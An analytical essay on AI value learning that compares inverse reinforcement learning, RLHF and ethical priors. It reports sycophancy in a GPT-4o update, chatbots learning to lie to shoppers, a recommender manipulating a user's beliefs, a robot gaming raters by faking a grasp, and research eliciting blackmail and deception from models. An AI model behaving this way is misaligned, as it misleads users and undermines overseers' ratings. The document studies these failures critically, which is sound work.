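*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the "preferentist" approach. Preferentists hold that people act more or less to satisfy their preferences, that a utility or reward function can represent these preferences, and that a rational agent maximises expected utility. They also hold that a machine should satisfy the preferences of the person it serves, or the aggregate preferences if it serves many people. IRL depends on the claim about how people act, and people who use IRL to build an assistant usually also accept the claim about what a machine should do.

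A preference ranks two options without giving the reasons for the ranking. Suppose a woman turns down a job at a tobacco company. She may object to the product or dislike the commute, and an observer who wants to predict her answer to the next offer has to know which. An IRL researcher can reply that the product and the commute can both be features, and that her choices among several jobs would reveal their weights.

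Tan and colleagues doubt that this works for concepts such as helpfulness. To judge whether an act helped somebody, one has to work out what that person was trying to do and whether the act made it easier. But a reward function can take the result of such a judgement as an input. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did something similar when they had experts score routes for sustainability, so the objection applies only to the features in common use. Tan and colleagues add that choices alone may contain too little information to teach a machine these concepts. They suggest it could learn them partly from language models, which pick up from text how people use evaluative words.

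People also can't always rank one good against another. A man may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where he is likely to be poor, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. He may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good. If he thought they were equally good, adding a hundred euros to one option would make him prefer it, but it doesn't. A reward function assigns each option one number, so it can't distinguish his position from indifference.

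An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality and saw many people like him choose each country half the time would conclude that the two were worth the same. With β = 1, a bonus of 0.5 for the secure country should then raise the share who choose it to 62 per cent. A machine that maximised the inferred reward on his behalf would send him abroad because of the bonus.

A model that gives each option a range of values avoids this. If the democracy is worth between 4 and 9 to him and the secure country between 5 and 8, the ranges overlap, and they still overlap after the bonus. The machine can then leave the decision to him. So the objection applies to models that assign single numbers. IRL could infer ranges instead, though this would be harder, because hesitation looks the same whether it comes from indifference or from incomparable goods, unless researchers test how people respond to small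 bonuses.

Tan and colleagues would go further and model a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against one another as far as the situation allows, and then acts. Because the weights may differ between situations, someone who has three values and faces twenty kinds of situation could have sixty weights, compared with three in an ordinary reward function. An observer would need far more evidence to infer them.

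### Rewards over whole histories

Whether an act keeps a promise depends on what was said earlier. An ordinary reward function scores single steps, so it cannot express the value of keeping a promise, just as it cannot express the consent norm in the hospital example. The usual reply is to assign utility to whole histories instead. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) accepts this reply in principle, but notes that a system that does this might need unlimited memory to know which history it is in.

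Answering the objection about promises by allowing richer rewards also makes values harder to infer. Suppose a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges. If the utility function is unrestricted, an observer can explain this by saying that she likes apples more than oranges, or by assigning a utility of 1 to this exact sequence of purchases and 0 to every other. The second explanation fits her purchases perfectly but doesn't help predict what she will buy on her next visit. A designer who allows richer rewards therefore needs a stronger prior to choose among them.

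Tan and colleagues propose a prior based on resource rationality, which Mindermann and Armstrong also mention. On this view, apparent biases are efficient uses of limited thinking. Under the prior, an observer gives more weight to decisions that someone thought about longer. If a man puts off a medical appointment on busy mornings but books one whenever he sits down with his calendar, the observer will conclude that he wants to go. The prior also rules out the perverse man in the wallet example, because working out the best action and then doing the opposite wastes thought.

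Tan and colleagues suggest that this may avoid the ambiguity that defeats a simplicity prior. It probably does exclude the worst cases, but it does so by assuming that people are trying to do well by their own standards. They present this assumption openly as part of the approach's appeal, because the approach tries to make sense of people as rational creatures. It could still mislead an observer about a habit that someone has thought about for years and still regrets. For example, a smoker who deliberates every evening and smokes anyway would appear to really want to smoke.

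### Standards that belong to a role

Tan and colleagues accept single-number rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another. They object to using them for an assistant that works across many parts of someone's life. Giving it a different reward for each kind of request is not enough. Suppose it earns 1 for every easy request it handles and 0.6 for every hard one. Ten easy requests earn 10 and ten hard ones earn 6, so the assistant gets more reward if it persuades its user to make easy requests instead of hard ones.

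One remedy they discuss is to make the assistant's preferences incomplete, so that it does its best with whatever requests arrive but doesn't prefer one series of requests to another. They say nobody knows how to build this at scale.

More generally, they want a machine to follow the standards of its role. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general assistant should behave as a good assistant would. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what its user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, lets the user's values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm other people. IRL is still useful for learning what each user prefers, but the assistant should follow the standards of its role when acting on those preferences.

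Roles can have bad standards, and people can disagree about what a good assistant would do. Tan and colleagues answer that everyone affected should negotiate the standards on terms that nobody could reasonably reject. They think people will agree on rules for a particular kind of machine more easily than on one scale for ranking all outcomes. This seems right, since people with very different religions follow the same highway code. Where no agreement exists, Tan and colleagues would use the norms that people would have agreed to. But somebody has to predict what those norms would be, and the prediction will depend on assumptions about what a reasonable person would accept.

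### What people do and what they ought to do

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, object that a machine that learns from behaviour will learn from bad behaviour too. They imagine a shopper with 50 dollars and a trinket that costs 30 and is worth 60 to her. If she buys it, she gains 30. If she walks out with it, she gains 60 but loses 100 if someone catches her. With a probability p of getting caught, and ignoring a small charge for time spent in the shop, stealing is worth

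60 − 100p

which is more than 30 whenever p is below 0.3. A machine that infers its reward from shoppers who act on this calculation will learn to steal.

Good conduct can also mislead it. If p is 0.4, stealing is worth only 20, and a perfectly rational thief buys the trinket every time, just as an honest shopper would. A machine that has watched only such thieves may behave well while the guard is there and steal once the guard leaves.

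A defender of IRL can say that the inference about the shoplifters was correct, since they do want the trinket and don't mind stealing it. On this view, the mistake was to adopt their values, and the designer could instead choose better demonstrators or also count the shopkeeper's wish for payment. Both remedies work, but choosing good demonstrators requires a standard of good conduct, and including the shopkeeper requires a view about whose wishes matter. The designer can't infer either from behaviour, because of the gap between "is" and "ought". A richer reward function would not help, so the objection applies to any use of IRL as a source of moral instruction, though not to its use for finding out what a particular person wants.

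Arnold and colleagues also argue that an ethical agent must be able to account for what it does. Suppose someone opens a fire hydrant during a drought. The neighbours will want to know whether she meant to put out a fire or to cool down some children, whether she knew she was breaking a rule about water use, and what she would have done if there had been no fire. Arnold and colleagues doubt that a machine trained by IRL could answer such questions, since it might learn which actions to take without learning the reasons for them.

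A machine with a reward function can explain some of its choices. If it opens a hydrant to put out a fire, it can report that purpose. It can also repeat its planning for a street with no fire and report that it would have left the valve shut. It would have more trouble explaining why wasting water is wrong. An inferred penalty of 5 for opening the hydrant might reflect a fine, the neighbours' annoyance or unfairness to people who are saving water. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) makes a similar point, that a single moral reward signal has room for only one kind of moral reason. This objection applies to a single unlabelled number, since a designer could keep separate, labelled rewards for legality and fairness. However, the labels would have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour.

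Arnold and colleagues prefer to store norms as explicit rules. In their example, an agent in a grid can reach either of two goals, and a rule forbids the nearer one. The agent considers only the actions that best satisfy the rule, chooses the most rewarding of these, and so goes to the farther goal. It can cite the rule if asked, and a person who disagrees can change the rule without retraining the whole system. But the rule is only that the agent must not be in the upper-left corner, so the agent can't explain what is wrong with that corner unless its designers have supplied a reason.

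### When people disagree about the prior

Suppose a poor man gives a tenth of his income to his temple every month. One observer sees this as evidence of what he values most. Another attributes it to social pressure and regards it as a mistake. Their priors differ, and Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem implies that we cannot tell from the man's behaviour which is right. A machine that manages his money will favour one view over the other however it treats the gift.

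Adding up everybody's preferences also requires a choice. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if people share the same beliefs and satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and if a machine satisfies them too and prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, and he needed a separate argument to make them equal. Even equal weights mean little until the utilities have a common unit. We cannot infer that unit from behaviour, because behaviour reveals only the product of β and the strength of each preference. Choosing a unit therefore requires a judgement about how to compare people.

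#### Adapting to each culture

One response is to let the machine learn the values of the community it serves, as Oliveira and colleagues proposed after their kitchen experiment. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) examined a possible drawback in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* They gave five language models questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, and compared the answers with those of people in "WEIRD" countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). They then used three of the models to judge whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or one of three regional charters, from South-East Asia, the Arab world and Africa.

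The models whose answers were less like those of WEIRD countries were 2 to 4 per cent more likely to give answers that violated human rights. Some models agreed, for instance, that a husband should always know where his wife is. This evidence is limited because the five models, all now old, differ in much besides culture, and agreeing with a survey statement is not the same as acting on it. In a manual check, 91 per cent of the judgements were accurate, so the error rate was larger than the difference between the models, although errors spread evenly across the models would not have produced that difference.

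The conflict does not depend on these figures. Such a survey records the mainstream opinion in each country. Where most people think that husbands should keep track of their wives, a machine that adapts to the culture will follow that opinion even when some wives object.

#### Using several priors

A designer could give the machine several priors and let it act on its own only when they all support the same action. Both views of the man who gives to his temple imply that he wants his rent paid, so the machine can pay it. They differ about the gift, so the machine should ask him. This is safer than relying on one prior, but his answer is also behaviour, and an observer who suspects social pressure behind the gift will suspect it behind the answer too.

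The machine therefore needs a rule for when disagreement continues. Tan and colleagues describe several, which lead to different results. Suppose 90 out of 100 people judge a joke harmless, and the ten who object all belong to the group it mocks. A majority vote allows the joke, while a rule that gives priority to the people most affected forbids it. There may be a factual reason to give them priority, since they probably know more about the harm, but anyone who does so is also taking a position on fairness. The designer must also decide which priors to include. Nobody would include the theory that people want the opposite of what they pursue, even though it fits all the behaviour.

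#### Law

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, suggest aligning AI with the law, because in a democracy the law comes from public procedures that people can contest and amend, while private companies write most of the rules that AI systems now follow. An AI system aligned with the law would not make fraudulent claims when selling a product, whether or not the law on fraud applies to machines.

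Law also helps an observer of behaviour because it already contains some normative assumptions about choice. Courts do not treat a contract signed at gunpoint as evidence of what the signer wanted, and doctors need consent from someone who understands the treatment. These doctrines separate choices that count as a person's own from choices that don't, which is part of what IRL needs. But they deal mainly with obvious cases, and would not show whether the man gives to his temple freely.

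Someone still has to choose among laws. A developer in one country may run a system on servers in a second for a user in a third, and Kolt and colleagues note that the relevant law could come from any of these places. They also leave open whether the machine should interpret a statute by its wording or by its purpose. Some legal concepts, such as criminal intent, may not apply to machines. Much bad conduct is also legal, such as breaking a promise to visit a friend. Kolt and colleagues accept this limit and describe legal alignment as a "lower bound" that other methods should supplement.

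#### Human rights

Human rights offer a standard that does not depend on any one country's law. In *Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?*, Google researchers Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran (2026) tried the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a basis for feedback to AI agents. They had two language models review 100 simulated failures, once using a list of human rights principles and once using a list of risks compiled from government and company policies.

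In one case, an agent searches for earlier inventions that resemble a new surgical suture, misses one described in a Japanese manual, and wrongly concludes that the suture can be patented. Reviewers with either list noticed the error. Those with the list of risks advised adding disclaimers and recommending a patent attorney, while those with the human rights list advised considering how a patent might keep the suture from poor patients and suggesting licences that would protect their access.

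This shows that the choice of standard changes the feedback, but Vazquez Llorente and colleagues did not train an agent on either kind of feedback, so the effect on behaviour is unknown. An inventor who asked only for a patent search might also think that the second reviewer had sided with the patients. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues acknowledge that rights can clash and that legal cultures settle such clashes differently. They would rather have agents consult court decisions than weigh the rights themselves.

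*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) introduces a test of whether language models can recognise human rights violations in described situations and connect them to the relevant law. A model could do well on this test and still violate rights when it acts.

IRL cannot do without a prior, and law and human rights do not remove the need to choose one. Their advantage is that people outside the laboratory can read, dispute and sometimes change them, which is harder with an assumption about β in a researcher's code.

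### Values that change

IRL usually assumes that a person's reward function stays the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, a person's mental state θ determines how they judge the machine's actions, and those actions can change θ.

One of their examples concerns Bob, who does not want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more. Seeing the first one is worth −100 to him, and once he has changed, each further one is worth 100. Suppose that showing him nothing is worth 0. A system that adds up his judgements as he makes them then calculates, over three steps,

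−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

and converts him. A system that maximises his original judgement would leave him alone. But if Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, that same objective would keep him one, and would win him back if he ever changed his mind.

The mathematics doesn't show which Bob is right. The same numbers could describe a man who dreads exercise and comes to love it, and many people would want the machine to encourage him. Carroll and colleagues call a problem like this normatively ambiguous, which means that no single policy is best according to every reward function the person might come to have. They compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each:

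| What the machine maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's judgement at each moment | It changes people so that they are easier to please |
| The person's final judgement of everything that happened | It has even more freedom to manipulate, since earlier objections do not count |
| The person's initial judgement | It can lock in old values, or make the person miserable for the sake of an old ambition |
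| The judgements the person would have had without the machine | It cannot help people to improve on that course, and may still influence them badly |
| The judgement at each moment, provided the person's values develop as they would have without the machine | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| The judgement of the next moment only | It offers clickbait, which pleases now and costs trust later |
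| The judgement of one mental state chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still push the person out of that state |
| No single judgement; it looks for a policy that every possible self finds at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective themselves. It would allow a language tutor whose lessons are worth 3 to the pupil now and 8 to the fluent speaker she may become. In Bob's case, the two selves disagree completely, so the system must do nothing. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that the system would often have to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues also warn that the objective may be too restrictive.

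Part of this problem comes from a narrow choice of reward. Shehab and colleagues showed that an observer can infer rewards that change over time, at least under strong assumptions about how often they change. But a machine that knew both of Bob's reward functions exactly would still have to decide which one to serve, and Carroll and colleagues point out that including θ in the state does not settle this. The difficulty therefore affects every method that targets people's preferences, including IRL.

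Kanwal and Tran argue that designers should control the machine's influence itself. They divide preferences into momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of someone's identity, and abstract values, and they review psychological research suggesting that people form all of these partly through the tools they use. They propose that the machine should promote well-being within five constraints. It should not set a person's wants against their deeper values, and the person should endorse the outcome when looking back. It should change their preferences only within limits, avoid making their factual errors worse, and keep their options open when it is unsure what they want.

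One constraint would not be enough. Bob, for example, would endorse his conversion after becoming a conspiracy theorist, so only the constraints on influence and on false beliefs could protect him. To limit influence, Kanwal and Tran compare the person's preferences with those they would have had under some baseline, such as no intervention. They cap both the difference at each moment and the total over time.

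The cap on the gap does not quite limit the speed of change, although they describe it that way. Suppose a reader's interest in long articles would have stayed at 0.6. One recommender cuts it to 0.3 in the first week and holds it there, while another lowers it by 0.1 a week for three weeks. Neither gap ever exceeds 0.3, so a cap of 0.3 allows both. Over the three weeks, the weekly gaps add up to 0.9 for the first recommender and 0.6 for the second, so only the cap on the sum can rule out the first while allowing the second.

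The choice of baseline matters more than the formula. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing a machine that teaches a pupil with a human tutor, since a good tutor is supposed to change what pupils care about. If the baseline were no intervention, a person's recovery from addiction would count as undue influence. They acknowledge that intervention may be necessary in such cases, and that the framework needs further moral commitments about which changes are improvements.

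## Ethical priors compared with short-term feedback

The recommender system in Carroll and colleagues' example learned from Bob's judgement of each item as he saw it, and chatbots trained by RLHF learn from similar evidence. Like inverse reinforcement learning, RLHF infers a reward function from human choices, so it also needs a choice model and a prior. Priors and feedback are therefore used together, although the claim that ethical priors are more stable than this kind of feedback presents them as alternatives.

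### RLHF as reward inference

When developers fit a reward model to raters' choices between two replies, A and B, they usually assume that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β R(A)) / (exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B)))

where R(A) is the total reward of reply A. This is the Boltzmann rule with two actions. Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, trace it to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. They describe RLHF as an inverse reinforcement learning problem, because it infers a hidden reward function from what people choose.

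Suppose a shopper asks a shop's chatbot for an 8K television and the shop has none. The chatbot claims in reply A that one of the televisions is 8K, and admits in reply B that none of them are. If raters who cannot check prefer A 88 per cent of the time, the reward model will score A higher than B by ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2 when β = 1. The formula has no term for a rater's false beliefs, so the raters' mistake counts as a preference for A.

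The ambiguities of the wallet example also arise here, because the choices again depend only on the product of β and the rewards. Raters also compare replies to the same question, so adding the same number to the reward of every reply to that question would not change the predicted choices. This is harmless while the system only picks a reply to the question it has received, but it could matter if the system can influence what people ask, like the assistant that earned more reward by steering its user towards easy requests.

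Developers seldom state the prior. Cai and colleagues do so in a Bayesian version of the method, which looks for a distribution q over reward functions that maximises

E[ log P(D | R) ] − KL( q(R) ‖ P(R) )

where D is the human data and the average is over reward functions drawn from q. The first term is high when those reward functions make the data probable. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between q and the prior P(R), so it penalises q for moving away from the prior. Cai and colleagues report better results than standard methods achieve, and they attribute the improvement to fuller use of the data, since their method also scores single replies and unfinished sentences. Their prior has no moral content. RLHF evidently has room for an ethical prior, but their results give no evidence that adding one would help.

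### Ratings before and after the consequences

A rater who judges advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the system giving the advice can influence that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, regard this as a basic fault of RLHF. They propose that a language model first simulate what the user would do next and what would result, and that the rater judge the advice after seeing the simulated outcome. The simulation may be inaccurate, but a chatbot that exaggerates a television's resolution doesn't improve the television in the simulation, so it gains nothing from the exaggeration.

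Liang and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise people on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, each customer had a requirement and a choice of three products, and only the chatbot could see a full list of the products' features. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an unsuitable product scored −1. A customer who bought a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying 500 for a television when the cheapest suitable one cost 400 scored 0.8. They call this score the true utility.

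A larger language model simulated the customers and raters and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each task. As training on immediate ratings continued, the simulated customers became more satisfied while their true utility fell, eventually below zero. When the raters saw some of the consequences before giving their ratings, both satisfaction and utility rose.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. They had trained both with direct preference optimisation, a variant of RLHF that trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

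| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once buyers knew whether the product was suitable (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have thought the two chatbots equally good. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction right after the conversation did not correlate significantly with true utility.

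This is good evidence that training on immediate ratings can make advice worse when users can't check it. The researchers could measure the harm because they assigned each participant a requirement, much as the experimenters set the goal in Lunar Lander. But the training ratings came from a language model, so the study does not show to what extent ratings from real people would have had the same effect. The improved chatbot also became more truthful through better-timed feedback alone, without being given an ethical prior.

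Hindsight also has a weakness, because a machine that maximises a person's final judgement can earn a good one by changing what the person wants, as Carroll and colleagues warned. In the shop, the requirement was fixed, so a chatbot could not have talked anyone out of wanting 8K. A chatbot that gives advice about careers or relationships has more opportunity to change what people want.

### The GPT-4o update

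OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar failure that reached the public in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

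OpenAI's tests before the launch did not reveal the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI chose to rely on the users' approval. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

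*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This admission carries weight because OpenAI has access to the training records. But the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI calls its account an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison with the same update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from them.

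The episode is also weak evidence for ethical priors. Another reward signal had previously restrained the model, and OpenAI does not explain what that signal measured. OpenAI's written standard, the Model Spec, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but it did not prevent the failure because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy.

### What raters believe about the system

Raters can also be wrong about the system they are training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one well away from it. A rater who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If training then produces a car that follows this preference but steers badly, it may go over the edge.

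They therefore replace the reward earned in each clip with the advantage of each action in the formula for the rater's choice. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the system's average behaviour in that situation, assuming the system afterwards behaves as the rater expects. For a simple case with error-free choices between single actions, they prove that if a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the loss can be up to ten times the rater's error.

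Dandekar and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent in a small maze with cliffs. The agent usually did better when the simulated raters knew how often it acted at random, but not always. When it acted at random half the time, its average score was −7.36 with raters who knew this and −8.45 with raters who expected no random actions. When it acted at random a tenth of the time, its average score was 1.47 with raters who knew this and 3.11 with raters who expected no random actions.

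They also ran a study with people. One group watched a video of a self-driving car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. After excluding inattentive participants and evening up the groups, the researchers analysed answers from 138 people.

Those who had seen the crash chose caution more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash was more cautious 31 percentage points more often than less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video, and the analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. So a rater's beliefs can affect the ratings, but the study does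 not show how much they distort ordinary ratings.

Raters can also misjudge what the system has just done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts an early experiment in which raters watched a simulated robot hand try to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed, from the camera's angle, to be holding it, and the raters approved. Training on this approval rewards the robot for putting its hand in front of the ball.

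Lang and Forré propose to credit the approval to what the rater believed had happened. In their model,

rating = Σ b_f w_f, summing over features f

where b_f is how strongly the rater believes that the clip shows feature f, and w_f is how much the rater values it. If we know that the rater believed the hand had grasped the ball, the approval is evidence that grasping is good. Some ambiguity can remain. If the rater believes in every clip that the hand both grasped the ball and lifted it, a rating of 3 could mean 1 for grasping and 2 for lifting, or the reverse. A clip that seems to show only a grasp would settle this. They prove that the ambiguity disappears when the rater's beliefs vary enough across clips to separate all the features that can occur.

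This work is purely theoretical, and it assumes that somebody knows what the rater believes. The ratings don't show this, since approval of a grasp and approval of a hand in front of a ball look the same in the data. Lang and Forré suggest that language models might help to model the rater's beliefs. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which language models led people short of time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs.

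### Building ethics in before the feedback

A literal ethical prior would be a Bayesian prior. The designer would choose a principle such as truthfulness, express it as a probability distribution, and let the system update that distribution as evidence arrives. The principle would guide the system while it has little data, but unlike a fixed rule, it could give way to strong evidence.

The obvious source for the probabilities is a collection of situations that people have labelled as right or wrong, but these labels are also human feedback. If a developer trains a model on them and then trains it further, the feedback has only moved to an earlier stage, and the later training may undo its effect. One advantage of collecting judgements early is that the system can't flatter the judges, because it doesn't exist yet. The judges can also be experts with time to think, but a developer could employ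 such judges later too, as part of RLHF.

A prior can correct for the way people err when they give feedback more easily than extra labels can. Suppose raters prefer a flattering reply to an honest one 60 per cent of the time. With β = 1, the flattering reply appears to be worth ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 more. Under a prior that raters overvalue flattery by 1, the difference becomes −0.59, so the system should be honest. More ratings of the same kind can't show whether the correction should be 1 or 0, because this is another case where the data can't change the odds. The designer would need other evidence, such as the hindsight ratings that Liang and colleagues collected, and a reason to trust it more than the original ratings.

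#### Interactionless inverse reinforcement learning

In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) argue on engineering grounds that RLHF and most IRL methods learn a reward while training a policy, which ties the reward to that policy. Developers then can't reuse the reward in another system or correct it without retraining. Peschl and colleagues had a similar problem when their learned rewards worked less well for an agent trained from scratch.

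Malomgré and Simoens would learn the reward directly from records of expert behaviour, without training an agent at the same time. A model gives each situation s a score E(s), and an adjustable increasing function g turns the score into a reward. Leaving out a coefficient that changes over time, the method maximises

(average of g(E(s)) over expert situations) − (average of g(E(s)) over negative examples)

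The result is a separate reward model that people can inspect and edit. Programs then search it for flaws, and human experts review the most important ones. An expert approves each repair only after it withstands further attacks and passes regression tests, which check that behaviour already known to be good still scores well.

This paper is a proposal, published in a conference track for new ideas, and it reports no experiments. Its only illustration is a three-dimensional toy world, where a model trained on a few expert samples extrapolates wrongly to a region the samples don't cover, and a repair corrects the error. The paper does not test whether agents trained with such a reward behave better than agents trained by RLHF.

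The score measures how closely a situation resembles the expert data, which is a poor substitute for measuring its value. It may be low for a good act that no expert happened to perform, and will be high for a bad habit that all the experts share. Malomgré and Simoens propose filtering the data against formal constraints that people define, which shifts part of the moral judgement to the choice of constraints.

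How the score enters training is just as important. For most purposes, Malomgré and Simoens would add it as potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. This is a safe way to speed up learning, but it cannot alter what a fully trained agent does. If a sales task rewards lying more than honesty, an agent with this kind of prior will still learn to lie. For policies that are unsafe from the start, they would use the score as a hard penalty instead. A penalty can change the best policy, so errors in the score can change it too.

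### Human text as a prior

Some researchers think that language models already have a good prior. During pretraining, before any human rates its replies, a model learns to predict enormous quantities of human writing. In *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that this produces something that "understands human values fairly innately now". The article also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from pretraining.

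Human writing contains regrets, excuses, praise and advice as well as descriptions of what people did. A model trained on it can probably predict that most people would call a daily smoker's habit a weakness if she keeps trying to quit, and would not call it a mistake never to have tried heroin. Mindermann and Armstrong argued that observers need shared assumptions like these and can't get them from behaviour alone. Text is a much richer source of such assumptions than a record of routes or purchases, but it doesn't refute their theorem, because writing is also behaviour and people write things they don't mean.

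A model that can predict moral judgements may not act on them. People also write sales patter, threats and flattery, and a model has to learn these too to predict text well. GPT-4o was pretrained like any other language model, and changes at a later stage were enough to make it sycophantic. Transformer notes that research designed to elicit bad behaviour from models has produced blackmail, deception and cheating. Such results show that learning from human text is not enough to guarantee good conduct, but they don't prove that the prior was bad, because they can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of later training.

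How much of the prior survives depends on how hard developers train the model afterwards. A common training objective, which appears in Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, rewards good replies and penalises divergence from a reference model:

E[ r(reply) ] − λ KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here π is the new policy, π_ref is the reference model, which is typically the model as it was before this stage, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective is

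π(reply) ∝ π_ref(reply) × exp( r(reply) / λ )

This has the same form as Bayes' theorem, with the earlier model as the prior. Suppose that model tells a customer a convenient lie 1 per cent of the time and the truth otherwise, and that the reward model scores the lie 2 points higher than the truth. With λ = 1, the new policy lies about 7 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.2, it lies more than 99 per cent of the time. A good prior can therefore limit the damage from a bad reward, but a developer can override it by making the penalty small enough.

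Researchers who are reassured by pretraining also rely on developers correcting their mistakes. Garriga-Alonso expects developers to fail many times and learn from it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, agrees that safeguards can improve step by step, but he told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. People could recognise GPT-4o's flattery within days, but they might miss a fault in work they can't evaluate, and then neither their ratings nor their corrections would help.

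### How close the experiments come to a direct comparison

To compare the two approaches directly, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on immediate ratings and another with an ethical prior, spend the same human effort on each, and judge both by outcomes that neither was trained on. Liang and colleagues used suitable outcomes but compared two kinds of feedback, rather than feedback with an ethical prior.

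Cheng and colleagues come closer in one respect, because they fixed the reward in advance from examples of proper conduct, much like a norm classifier. They had a language model write safe refusals to harmful requests in seven categories, then used IRL to infer a reward model for each category from these examples. They report that training language models with these rewards improved safety more than the other alignment methods they tried, without a loss of usefulness. But they also balanced the data across categories and adjusted the rewards to the difficulty of each request, so the advantage may not come from IRL. Refusals are also only a narrow part of ethics, and the experiment did not address whether raters had seen the consequences.

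The results of Peschl and colleagues' emergency task favoured learning norms first. However, the simulated judge always knew how many people each attempt had saved, so its comparisons did not have the flaw that critics see in short-term feedback.

### Four senses of stability

The claim that priors are more stable could mean that a system's values persist as it gets more data, in new situations, under strong training pressure against them, or over the years. The evidence differs for each of these meanings.

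#### More data

A prior that can learn from evidence can also learn from bad evidence. Suppose a designer gives a system a prior worth 100 ratings, 99 of which favour honesty over flattery. It then receives 10,000 real ratings, of which 6,000 favour flattery. The updated estimate of how often flattery is the better reply is

(1 + 6,000) / (100 + 10,000) ≈ 0.59

which is almost exactly what the ratings alone would give. The designer could make the prior worth a million ratings, but then it would also resist the ratings when they were right.

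An assumption is completely unaffected by more ratings only if the ratings can't test it, as with the size of the correction for flattery, and this is true whether the assumption is right or wrong. Estimates from short-term feedback also settle down with more data, but they settle on the wrong answer if the raters share a bias. Neither approach has a general advantage here. Which is better depends on whether the fixed assumption is more accurate than the assumption that raters make no systematic mistakes.

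#### New situations

Liang and colleagues also tested their shopping chatbots on questions unrelated to shopping. On one set of tests for false statements, where higher is better, the original Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.43 and the version trained with hindsight 0.50. On a test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the scores were 0.685, 0.700 and 0.667 respectively. Training on shopping feedback therefore affected behaviour on other tasks. Hindsight training improved it, while training on immediate ratings may have made it slightly worse, though the harm was much smaller than on the shopping task.

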